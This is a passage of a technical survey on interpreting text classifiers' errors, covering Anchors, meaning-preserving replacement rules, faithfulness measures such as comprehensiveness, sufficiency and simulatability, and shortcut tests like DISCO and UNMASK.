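|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, all positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Linear, less than 75% confident | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Ten-layer network, all positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Ten-layer network, less than 75% confident | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The match is poor for confident predictions, even for the linear classifier. For such predictions, many short sets of words pass the threshold, and the program returns one of them more or less at random. The results for networks are encouraging, but these networks used the same weighted word counts as the linear classifiers. A model such as BERT also uses word order, and blanking half of a text is a substantial change to its input. The theory therefore does not establish what Anchors returns for most current text classifiers.

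Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, tried Anchors on three models that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. With the default settings, Anchors often failed to finish a single document within an hour, so they lowered the threshold to 0.75 and limited the number of altered texts per candidate to 200. With these settings, repeated runs on the same document agreed poorly, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The limit on samples probably reduced the agreement, so Anchors may be more consistent without it, but anyone who needs an answer in minutes has to accept similar limits.

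They also deleted up to ten of the anchor's words from each document. This changed the label of every document that the detector had originally misclassified, compared with 75% when they deleted random words. In correctly classified documents, deleting the anchor's words reduced accuracy by 28 points, and deleting random words reduced it by 51. The smaller drop isn't necessarily a failure of Anchors, because an anchor only has to be enough for the prediction. If other words in the document are also enough, the label stays the same without the anchor.

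The anchors also depend on how replacement words are chosen. Lopardo and colleagues repeated one experiment with BERT filling the gaps in 50 restaurant reviews. The ranking still predicted the anchors well (0.83), but the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to find. Sentences break when words are replaced with a placeholder and can become absurd when the replacements are random. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked a model which animal was featured in a picture, it answered "dog", and the anchor was "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". This shows that the model hardly used the rest of the question, but a user would never ask such a question, so we may learn little from the anchor about errors in normal use.

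### Replacements that should not matter

Meaningless alterations are less of a problem if every altered sentence has to mean the same as the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, look for search-and-replace rules, such as "movie" → "film", that keep the meaning but turn correct predictions into wrong ones. Their program finds them in five steps:

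1. It translates a correctly classified sentence into French and Portuguese and back again to produce paraphrases. It scores each by how probable it is compared with getting the original sentence back, and drops those below a threshold based on crowd workers' judgements.
2. It keeps the paraphrases that change the prediction.
3. It turns each change into several candidate rules. "What color is it?" → "Which color is it?" gives "What" → "Which", but also the narrower "What" + noun → "Which" + noun.
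4. It discards rules that preserve the meaning in less than 90% of cases. "What" → "Which" fails because it produces sentences like "Which is he doing?".
5. It selects a small set of rules that change many predictions without duplicating each other. A person then rejects any that alter the meaning.

These are some of the rules it found:

| Task | Replacement | Correct predictions that became wrong |
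|---|---|---:|
| Sentiment of film reviews | is → was | 4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | movie → film | 2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | film → movie | 1% |
| Questions about pictures | What + noun → Which + noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about pictures | color → colour | 2.2% |
| Questions about passages (BiDAF) | ? → ?? | 3% |

The percentages are shares of all correct predictions, including those on texts the rule doesn't apply to. For example, if "is" occurred in 40% of the review sentences, a figure of 4% would mean that the replacement changed the prediction for one in ten of the sentences containing "is".

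The sentiment classifier labelled "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" negative, but switched to positive when "film" replaced "movie". It labelled "Excellent film" positive and "Excellent movie" negative. The rules suggest that the classifier treated "film" as a sign of praise and "movie" as a sign of criticism. The flips show that the output depended on the word in these sentences, which a high error rate on reviews with "movie" would not show. For the questions about pictures, Ribeiro and colleagues also identify a likely cause: none of the training questions began with "Which".

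To provide a comparison with the program, 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing wrote their own replacement rules. Each person had about 15 minutes per task to write up to ten rules, with immediate feedback on how many predictions changed. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that kept the meaning. Their own rules changed 3.0% of correct predictions on picture questions and 3.3% on review sentences, while the program's rules that they accepted changed 14.2% and 10.9%. Reviewing rules also took less time than writing them.

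People were still necessary, because on average they rejected more than half of the program's rules for picture questions, including one that replaced "on" with "in". Both the people and the program developed their rules on the data used to score them. The program tried far more candidates, so its lead might shrink on new sentences, though a gap this large is unlikely to disappear.

The rules cover only a narrow range of rewordings, so a classifier could pass every replacement rule and still fail when someone expresses the same opinion in a different way. The translation method tends to keep the sentence structure. It is also unreliable for long texts, so Ribeiro and colleagues applied it only to sentences. In a separate test, crowd workers' paraphrases of review sentences differed from the originals by 43 characters on average, while the program's paraphrases differed by 9.

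### From single texts to a whole dataset

Replacement rules are global because the program selects them by their effect on many sentences. DISCO's rules are also global. An anchor explains only one prediction, so an overview requires anchors for many texts, which are slow to compute. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds per anchor for the language model Llama 3 8B on short film reviews. At that rate, their 2,100 reviews would take over 12 days. Their faster version stores unfinished anchors and reuses them for similar texts. If "best" was part of an anchor for one review, the search for a similar one might start from "nice". This cut the average to 59 seconds, or about a day and a half for all the reviews, while the average anchor grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words.

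Thousands of anchors, like the 4,100 patterns from the name-recognition system, are too many to read. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore select a few that together apply to as many cases as possible. In data on whether released prisoners were rearrested, one anchor applied to 4.8% of cases on average, while ten selected anchors together covered about half. But those records have few fields, such as marital status and prior offences. Reviews draw on thousands of words, so ten anchors would probably cover a much smaller share of reviews.

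The Alan Turing Institute lists the lack of global insight among the limitations of Anchors. A selected set of anchors can offer some global insight, but only if the anchors hold for real texts. The 95% precision threshold doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to altered copies of one text. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same review. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each anchor has high precision, but that precision is also measured on altered copies. As with cluster descriptions, the solution is to check each anchor on every real text that fits it.

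Even an anchor that passes this check may not describe an error group. Suppose 200 reviews contain both "masterpiece" and "brilliant", and the classifier labels 190 of them positive. The rule that these words lead to a positive label has a precision of 95% on real reviews. If 182 of the positive labels and all 10 negative labels are correct, the classifier makes 8 errors, a rate of 4%. If its overall error rate is 10%, it does better than usual on these reviews. The anchor may accurately describe how the classifier mislabeled "Hardly a masterpiece, despite a brilliant cast", but a developer who stopped the classifier from relying on the two words could lose many of the 182 correct predictions to fix 8 errors.

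## What faithfulness means, and how an accurate error rule can lack it

An anchor can correctly describe how a classifier reaches a label on reviews where the classifier makes few errors. Conversely, a rule can identify a classifier's errors very accurately but lack faithfulness, because it gives a wrong idea of how the classifier made them.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, where "reasoning" means whatever computation leads from the text to the label. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but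 unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking cases more and so make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model made its predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, or how far an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from faithfulness.

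Rule precision depends on the reference labels. If annotators corrected 20 of the labels on the "hardly" reviews, the precision of the "hardly" rule would change, but the classifier's computation would not. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use reference labels, because the labels reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They also exclude human ratings of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

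Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation that people can read only approximates a neural network, so a researcher who looks for an input where the two differ will find one. They consider it unproductive to keep rejecting methods over such counterexamples. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful on some kinds of text but not others. Likewise, the error rule "the classifier ignores 'hardly'" could be accurate for 18 of the 30 errors and wrong for the other 12. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

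### From "where" to "because"

The step from a pattern in the errors to a cause is easy to take. For "hardly", the argument runs as follows:

1. The classifier mislabels 60% of the reviews that contain "hardly" and 7% of the others.
2. The figures are about the same on new reviews, so the difference is not due to chance.
3. If a property reliably goes together with a classifier's errors, the classifier handles that property badly.
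4. So the classifier mislabels these reviews because of "hardly".

Counting can establish that the pattern exists and recurs, but not the general principle about properties and errors, which people seldom write down. Hedderich and colleagues are careful when they introduce "how many", saying that if the words occur mainly in misclassified questions, this *can* indicate that a model has trouble with counting. They also describe their patterns as correlated with misclassifications. Later in the same paper, though, they say the patterns reveal that the models struggle with counting, spatial orientation and reading. That may well be true, but the patterns alone don't show it.

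### A classifier that reads nothing

A classifier that labels every text positive, whatever it contains, makes 500 errors on 1,000 reviews if half of them are negative. If "unwatchable" occurs in 40 of the reviews, all negative, then the rule that the classifier mislabels reviews containing "unwatchable" has a precision of 100%. The rule will stay that precise on new reviews as long as no positive review uses the word.

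A rule learner could find this rule. By PREMISE's formula, the pattern saves about 41 bits and takes about 31 to state. A developer would probably conclude that the classifier had never learned what "unwatchable" means, and might collect more reviews that contain the word.

But the output doesn't depend on any word. Deleting "unwatchable", or replacing the whole review with unrelated text, would leave the label positive. The rule is accurate because an error occurs when f(x) differs from y, and "unwatchable" predicts y. Since f(x) is always positive, the errors are the negative reviews, so anything that predicts a negative review also predicts an error.

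Comparing reviews that have the same reference label reveals this case. The classifier mislabels every negative review, with or without "unwatchable", so the word makes no difference. DISCERN clusters the texts within each label, but this would not reveal the case, because it then compares each cluster's error rate with the overall rate. Every cluster of negative reviews would have an error rate of 100%, compared with 50% overall, so DISCERN would try to describe them all.

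This check controls only for the reference label. In a real classifier's errors, a word may also correlate with the review's length, its subject, or how carefully someone labelled it.

### Three situations behind the same 60%

The classifier may have made 30 errors in the 50 reviews with "hardly" because it misinterprets the word, for example by always treating it as a sign of a negative opinion.

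A classifier that cuts off the end of long reviews could produce the same counts. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the film reviews in the benchmark *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) average 774. *ERASER* gets round the limit by processing long reviews in pieces and combining the results with another network, but a simpler program drops everything after the limit. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 reviews are too long, and that their writers tend to give the verdict at the end. Half of the long reviews contain "hardly", and none of the shorter ones happen to. If the classifier gets 60% of the long reviews wrong, it makes 30 errors on those with "hardly" and 30 on those without. With the other 40 errors on short reviews, these figures match the original table exactly, even though the word has no effect on the output.

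Or the annotators may have made the mistakes. If they took "hardly a masterpiece" for praise in 30 of the 50 reviews, and the classifier labelled all 50 correctly, then 30 of its correct labels would count as errors.

More reviews from the same source would show the same 60% in each situation, so telling the situations apart requires checks other than a test on new data.

| Check | Classifier misreads "hardly" | Long reviews lose their ending | Annotators made mistakes |
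|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the sentence without "hardly" but keep its meaning | Label often changes | Label rarely changes | Label rarely changes |
| Compare reviews of similar length with and without "hardly" | Difference remains | Difference disappears | Difference remains |
| Move the end of each review to the front | Most errors remain | Many errors disappear | Most errors remain |
| Ask new annotators, who can't see the old labels | Labels stand | Labels stand | Many labels change |

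Each situation may also account for some of the 30 errors. An analyst would then have to run the checks on individual reviews and count the results.

The repairs also differ. Training on more reviews with "hardly" might help a classifier that misinterprets the word, but would do little for one whose input omits the verdict. If the same hurried annotators labelled the new reviews, the classifier would learn to repeat their mistake.

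The unlabelled Bible passages in the name-recognition data are a real example of the labelling problem. The pattern of "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" was accurate, and it would probably hold for other passages with unmarked names. But it doesn't show that the system can't recognise biblical names, since a system that was better at finding names would have scored worse on these passages.

### What an accurate error rule is still good for

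Error rules still have many uses that don't require knowing the cause of the errors. The rule about "unwatchable" misrepresents the constant classifier, but a company that sent those 40 reviews to a human reader would correct 40 real errors. The pattern of biblical names was also useful, because it led Hedderich and colleagues to passages that lacked labels.

Hedderich and colleagues also used their patterns to improve the name-recognition system. They took the 50 patterns that shortened the description most, drew five sentences for each from the training part of the second dataset, and trained the system further on these sentences. Its F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 when they drew sentences at random. They didn't need to know why the system failed on any of the patterns.

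Even here, the cause affects what the improvement means. If the sample included unlabelled Bible passages, the system may have learned to leave the names in such passages unmarked, which would raise its score but make it worse at recognising names. Similarly, if annotators mislabelled the "hardly" reviews, a human reader who checked all 50 would find no wrong output to correct.

The defence therefore justifies using the error rule to decide which texts to inspect, but not to explain why the classifier fails or to choose a repair that works for only one of the possible causes. Those uses need evidence about how the classifier produces its output, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this.

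### Removing words and keeping only those words

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for a rationale, a set of words r that someone offers as the reason for a prediction. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for the full text x. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

In both formulas, p refers to the label the classifier chose for the full text, even if the shortened text would get a different one. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the reasons for a label ought to lower the classifier's confidence in it. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a low value means that the words alone support the label about as well as the whole text does.

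In the earlier invented review, "Hardly a masterpiece, despite a brilliant cast", the points (2 for "masterpiece", 1 for "brilliant" and −2 for "hardly") add up to 1, so the model wrongly labels it positive. If the model turns a total t into a probability with the common formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the full review has p(x) = 0.73.

| Words named as the reason | p with only these words | Sufficiency (low is good) | p without these words | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
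|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| masterpiece, brilliant | 0.95 | −0.22 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| masterpiece | 0.88 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| hardly | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.95 | −0.22 |

The two words of praise score best on both measures, and they do produce the positive label. "Hardly" scores worst on both, yet removing it changes the probability by 22 points, so the output depends on it. The measures are designed for words that support the predicted label, and "hardly" counts against it. An analyst could be right to suspect that the classifier gives "hardly" too little weight, but these scores would still make the word look like a bad explanation.

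Tests of this kind assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, though they don't necessarily endorse it, and exceptions are easy to find. Suppose a classifier gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "brilliant", and 0.1 otherwise. In a review with both words, removing "superb" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as for a word the classifier ignores. But its sufficiency is also 0, which is good. If the classifier instead requires both "very" and "good", removing "good" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8, but keeping only "good" gives a sufficiency of 0.8, which is bad.

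Judged by sufficiency alone, "unwatchable" would also pass as a reason for the constant classifier's positive labels. The classifier gives every text the same probability, so every word has a sufficiency of 0. Only the comprehensiveness of 0 shows that the word makes no difference. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, makes a related point about reading the two measures together. If an explanation's evidence becomes better at supporting the label on its own, but removing it matters less, then the evidence summarizes the case for the label well, but the model could have reached the same label from other parts of the text.

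DeYoung and colleagues applied both measures to a film-review classifier built on BERT. They removed, or kept only, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as ranked by each explanation method, then averaged the results. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09. A random ranking had 0.06 and 0.33. The classifier's attention weights, which determine how it combines information from different words, agreed best with the evidence that human annotators had marked (0.42, against 0.28 for LIME), but their comprehensiveness was only 0.13. People might therefore find the attention weights more plausible, although removing the words that LIME picked affected the classifier more.

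### Texts unlike the training data

The main objection to these measures is that shortened texts differ from anything the classifier has learned to handle. Training on whole reviews doesn't prepare a classifier to judge a fragment like "Masterpiece brilliant". When its confidence falls, the cause may be that it relied on the deleted words or that the remaining text is too unusual.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) develops this objection for placeholders. If the placeholder for a missing word never occurs in the training data, the model can't have learned how to handle it. Its output then depends largely on the tendencies it had before training and on incidental choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every real review and still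 give the same rationale different scores.

A more natural replacement may remove less information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found this trade-off in images, where the replacements that removed information most effectively also moved the images furthest from the training data. Similarly, in text, if a language model fills the gap in "a ___ cast", the sentence will look natural, but the new word could be "superb", which restores the praise the test was supposed to remove.

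Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still in use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) chose them because they are quick to compute and because an earlier comparison with four other measures found that they favoured more faithful explanations. However, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) explain in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* that the comparison used random importance scores as its unfaithful explanations. A useful measure must separate real explanations from random scores, but a measure that does so may still rate a misleading explanation as highly as a good one.

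### Agreement between explanation methods

Another approach is to compare an explanation with one from a different method. If A and B are the sets of words that two methods pick, a simple measure of agreement is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The assumption is that two methods are unlikely to pick the same words unless the classifier uses them. For the misclassified review, the anchor is "masterpiece" and "brilliant", which are enough for the label. A method that picks the two words with the largest effects on the score, in either direction, returns "masterpiece" and "hardly". Both methods describe the classifier correctly, but their agreement is only 1/3 because they select words by different criteria.

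*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that even faithful methods can produce different explanations because they calculate importance differently. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and *XAI-Units* (2025) cites it as a reason to test the methods themselves.

High agreement is also weak evidence if the methods are similar. Two programs that both blank out words may produce the same mistaken explanation because the classifier reacts oddly to blanks. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* similarly warns that some faithfulness measures resemble LIME so closely that they may favour it. Such a bias could explain part of LIME's success in the film-review results, since LIME chooses words by altering the text and observing the output, much as the measures do.

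### Predicting the classifier's output

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava use the formula

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of the model's outputs that a person, or another model, predicts correctly. If the explanation is itself a set of rules that assigns labels, researchers can instead count how often its labels match the model's, which they call fidelity.

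Suppose a reader who always recognises a review's true sentiment has to predict the classifier's label for the 50 reviews that contain "hardly". She expects the classifier to be right unless she has the error rule, which leads her to expect a mistake and predict the opposite label.

If the classifier misreads "hardly", the reader predicts 20 labels correctly without the rule and 30 with it, so the rule has a simulatability of 20 percentage points. The result is the same if the classifier loses the end of long reviews. But if the annotators made the mistakes, the classifier labelled all 50 reviews correctly, and the rule lowers the reader's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Simulatability can therefore reveal wrong reference labels, which rule precision can't, but it doesn't distinguish a misread word from a missing verdict.

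The rule about "unwatchable" would have even higher simulatability, the highest possible, although the word has no effect on the constant classifier's output. Without the rule, the reader would expect the classifier to label these reviews negative and would be wrong every time, but with it she would always be right.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is doubtful for any limited set of texts. If "superb" and "brilliant" always appear together in the reviews, a classifier that reads only "superb" and one that reads only "brilliant" will give identical outputs. An explanation that is correct for one would predict the other's outputs just as well. An explanation can also help people predict an output by revealing it, as "the classifier chose positive" does, without giving any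 reason for it.

### When the measures disagree

Recent studies have found that faithfulness measures often give conflicting results. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several measures ranked explanation methods for models that process documents. One measure had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two had no correlation with the rest. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two measures to pick which of a language model's own explanations to include as examples in its prompts. They found that such measures can disagree substantially, which affected which explanations were chosen and how much they helped the model on new questions.

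A deliberately incorrect explanation can also score well on a measure. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes an experiment with image models in which one such explanation, called Fake-CAM, scored better than leading methods on existing measures.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that researchers should not treat any single measure as authoritative. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This is safer than choosing the measure with the most flattering result, but a developer still won't know which explanation to act on.

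Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many of the disagreements among these criteria are not measurement errors. A list of words given as an explanation could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support it, which sufficiency tests.

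They use an artificial model to prove that such measures can conflict with each other. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Infidelity, the third measure in their example, is the average squared difference between the effects that an explanation predicts and the changes that actually occur when the features are altered. Each of their three explanations assigns importance to all four features, and the two features it rates most important form its rationale.

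| Two most important features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The one with a perfect infidelity score predicts exactly the effect of removing any single feature, but it is the worst on the other two measures.

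Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people will use the explanation for. Their example is a notice that tells applicants why a lender refused them credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the two linked factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either linked factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

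A developer who wants to repair a classifier, like the applicant, needs to know what would happen after a change. Testing one change at a time isn't always enough. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither seems to matter.

A measure of faithfulness can fit its purpose and still not work. Zaman and Srivastava tested whether such measures work by creating pairs of language models that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both models should answer no, but the first has the false information that she is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first model but not the second. For the first model, a good measure should therefore score it higher than "she is a lawyer".

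They applied seven measures, including simulatability, to two language models and four tasks, and all seven often failed to do better than chance. Measures with a continuous score did better than those with a yes-or-no result. The test depends on the quality of the edits, because a model may answer no for some reason other than the false fact. The test uses explanations written in sentences, so it doesn't directly show how well comprehensiveness and sufficiency work for lists of words. But unlike the comparison with random scores, it checks whether a measure can identify which of two sensible explanations fits the model.

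## Testing whether the model depends on the pattern a rule names

A counterfactual edit, such as rewording a review to remove "hardly", changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest the same to see whether the model's label changes. It tests a specific rule about a specific model.

Researchers can test a rule-finding method by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add a phrase to training texts with a certain label, train a classifier, and check whether the method finds the phrase. As in the tests of PREMISE, they know part of what the method should find in advance.

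### Moving phrases into neutral texts

Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, used both tests. Their program, DISCO, looks for word sequences that push a classifier towards a label whatever the rest of the text contains. Like an anchor, a DISCO rule describes the classifier's output and not its errors, but it applies to the whole dataset. The program finds rules in three steps:

1. It collects word sequences that occur often in the training texts. For film reviews, these are sequences of four to ten words that occur in at least 20 reviews.
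2. It runs the classifier on the training texts and keeps the sequences that go together strongly with one of the predicted labels.
3. It inserts each remaining sequence into other texts and keeps it if the classifier's average prediction for that label is above 0.7.

The measure in step 2 is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For a sequence s and a predicted label y,

NPMI(s; y) = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / −log P(s, y).

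Here P(y | s) is the share of texts containing s that get the label y, P(y) is the share of all texts that get y, and P(s, y) is the share of all texts that contain s and get y. The result is 1 if s and y always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose a classifier labels half of 1,000 reviews negative, including 90% of those that contain phrase A and 90% of those that contain phrase B. If A occurs in 500 reviews and B in 50, A has an NPMI of 0.74 and B only 0.19. NPMI therefore gives common phrases higher scores for the same share of negative labels, and a rare shortcut may never reach step 3.

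Step 3 is needed because a phrase may correlate with a label only through the other words in the same texts. Zhang and colleagues give the example of training data in which every book review is positive and every film review is negative. A classifier may then learn to treat "this book" as a sign of praise. If it has, it should label even a sentence like "This book is on the table" as positive. DISCO uses only neutral contexts, for which the classifier's probability is close to 50%, so that the other words don't decide the label.

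For BERT, the number of sequences left after each step was as follows.

| Dataset | Frequent sequences | After NPMI | After insertion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC (answers to questions about a passage) | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (relevance of documents on climate) | 272 | 79 | 77 |

Insertion removed three-quarters of the candidates for SST-2 but only three of the 130 for MultiRC. Perhaps nearly all the MultiRC candidates were real shortcuts, but the test may also be too easy to pass, because the label of a neutral text is the easiest to change. In the points system used earlier, a phrase worth 1 point raises the probability of a positive label from 0.50 to 0.73 in a neutral text, which is enough to pass. In a review already at −3 points, the same phrase raises the probability from 0.05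 to 0.12, and the label stays negative. A phrase can therefore pass even if it seldom decides the label of a real review.

The edited texts are also often ungrammatical. To test "'t seem to" as a sign of a negative review, DISCO produced "general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". These texts raise the same doubts as texts with deleted or blanked-out words. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neutral contexts can differ from the training texts and leave better ways of producing contexts to future work. Inserting random phrases into the same contexts would be a useful control because it would show how the classifier labels broken sentences in general.

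### How well DISCO's rules held up

Zhang and colleagues checked the rules against LIME and ExPred, two programs that explain single predictions. ExPred learns from evidence marked by people to pick out the important words. The agreement score is high when the words in a rule are near the top of the explainer's ranking. They calculated it for the 15 sequences with the highest coverage, with and without the insertion test.

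| Dataset | LIME, NPMI only | LIME, full DISCO | ExPred, NPMI only | ExPred, full DISCO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.680 | 0.695 |
| SST-2 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.779 | 0.824 |
| MultiRC | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.814 |

The insertion test changed the scores by only −0.010 to +0.045. If agreement with LIME and ExPred were a good measure of dependence, a simple correlation filter would do almost as well as the full method.

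The score is probably not a good measure of whether the model depends on the pattern a rule names, since neither explainer is certain to be faithful and the scoring is lenient. In Zhang and colleagues' example of how the score works, a text has three words with importance 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and a rule names the first two. The rule includes the least important word and leaves out the second most important, but it still scores 0.89. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for randomly chosen sequences, so it is harder to judge whether 0.8 or 0.9 is high.

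The planted phrases are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues put strings such as "ten nine eight seven" at the start of training texts. In different runs, the phrases appeared in 20% or 80% of the texts, and 60% or 90% of those texts had the same label. When the phrases were common and strongly associated with a label, DISCO found all of them on every dataset except SST-2. A strong association with a label helped DISCO find the phrases more than high frequency did.

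The classifier may never have learned a phrase that DISCO missed. This is especially likely at 60%, where the phrase is only weakly associated with the label. Test accuracy can't show whether it did, because the test texts contained no planted phrases, and a classifier that relies on a phrase when it appears could still do well on texts without it. The paper also describes the effect on performance inconsistently, reporting an 18.8% loss in the abstract but calling the effect minimal in the discussion of the results. A more direct check would be to add each phrase to texts with the opposite label and count how many predictions change.

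Zhang and colleagues also asked four machine-learning developers to judge whether each rule was a "wrong reason", meaning that it made no sense or was implausible for the task. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), ranged from −0.041 for an older type of neural network on SST-2 to 1 on MultiRC. Developers can easily agree that "of the world trade center" is a bad reason to call an answer false. They found it harder to judge "n't" as a sign of a negative review, because the word carries some information about sentiment.

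These judgements are about plausibility, so they can't confirm that a classifier depends on a phrase. They can help people decide what to do once other evidence has shown that it does. For example, DISCO found that "this film" led to a negative label in a classifier trained on full reviews and a positive label in one trained on SST-2. If both rules are right, at least one classifier has learned something about its dataset that has little to do with sentiment.

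### Minimal edits that keep the right answer

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edit real texts instead of inserting phrases into borrowed ones. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, a large dataset for this task.

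To start the search, GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern, such as "more than half of the words overlap" or "the hypothesis contains a word from this list of negations", as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Unlike a description from DISCERN, the program doesn't depend on how another language model interprets it.

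GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava then used Fisher's exact test to look for patterns associated with a reference label. They corrected for the number of tests, which PREMISE doesn't do, and repeated the test on held-out data. They kept ten patterns that passed and had high scores for strength, coverage and precision.

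Before editing any text, they checked whether the classifiers made the errors each pattern would predict. For instance, negation is more common in contradictions, so they took pairs with negation that were not contradictions and counted how often the classifier called them contradictions. The pattern passed if this happened more often than for pairs without negation. This is an error rule in the usual sense. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers.

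For the edits, GPT-4o rewrote each text to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label without seeing the original one. Ravuru and Srivastava then calculated

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. They concluded that a classifier depended on a pattern if its probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was statistically significant (p below 0.01).

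Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT, but only six did for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern and associated label | Odds ratio | BERT's Δp (points) | BERT depends on it | RoBERTa depends on it |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| More than two shared words: entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
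| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise: neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis: contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis: contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing": contradiction | 8.0 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis: contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

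For RoBERTa, four patterns were associated with errors, but removing them had no clear effect on its predictions. An analyst who had only counted errors would have reported ten shortcuts for both models. Both models received the same edited texts, so a flaw in the edits can't easily explain why they clearly affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

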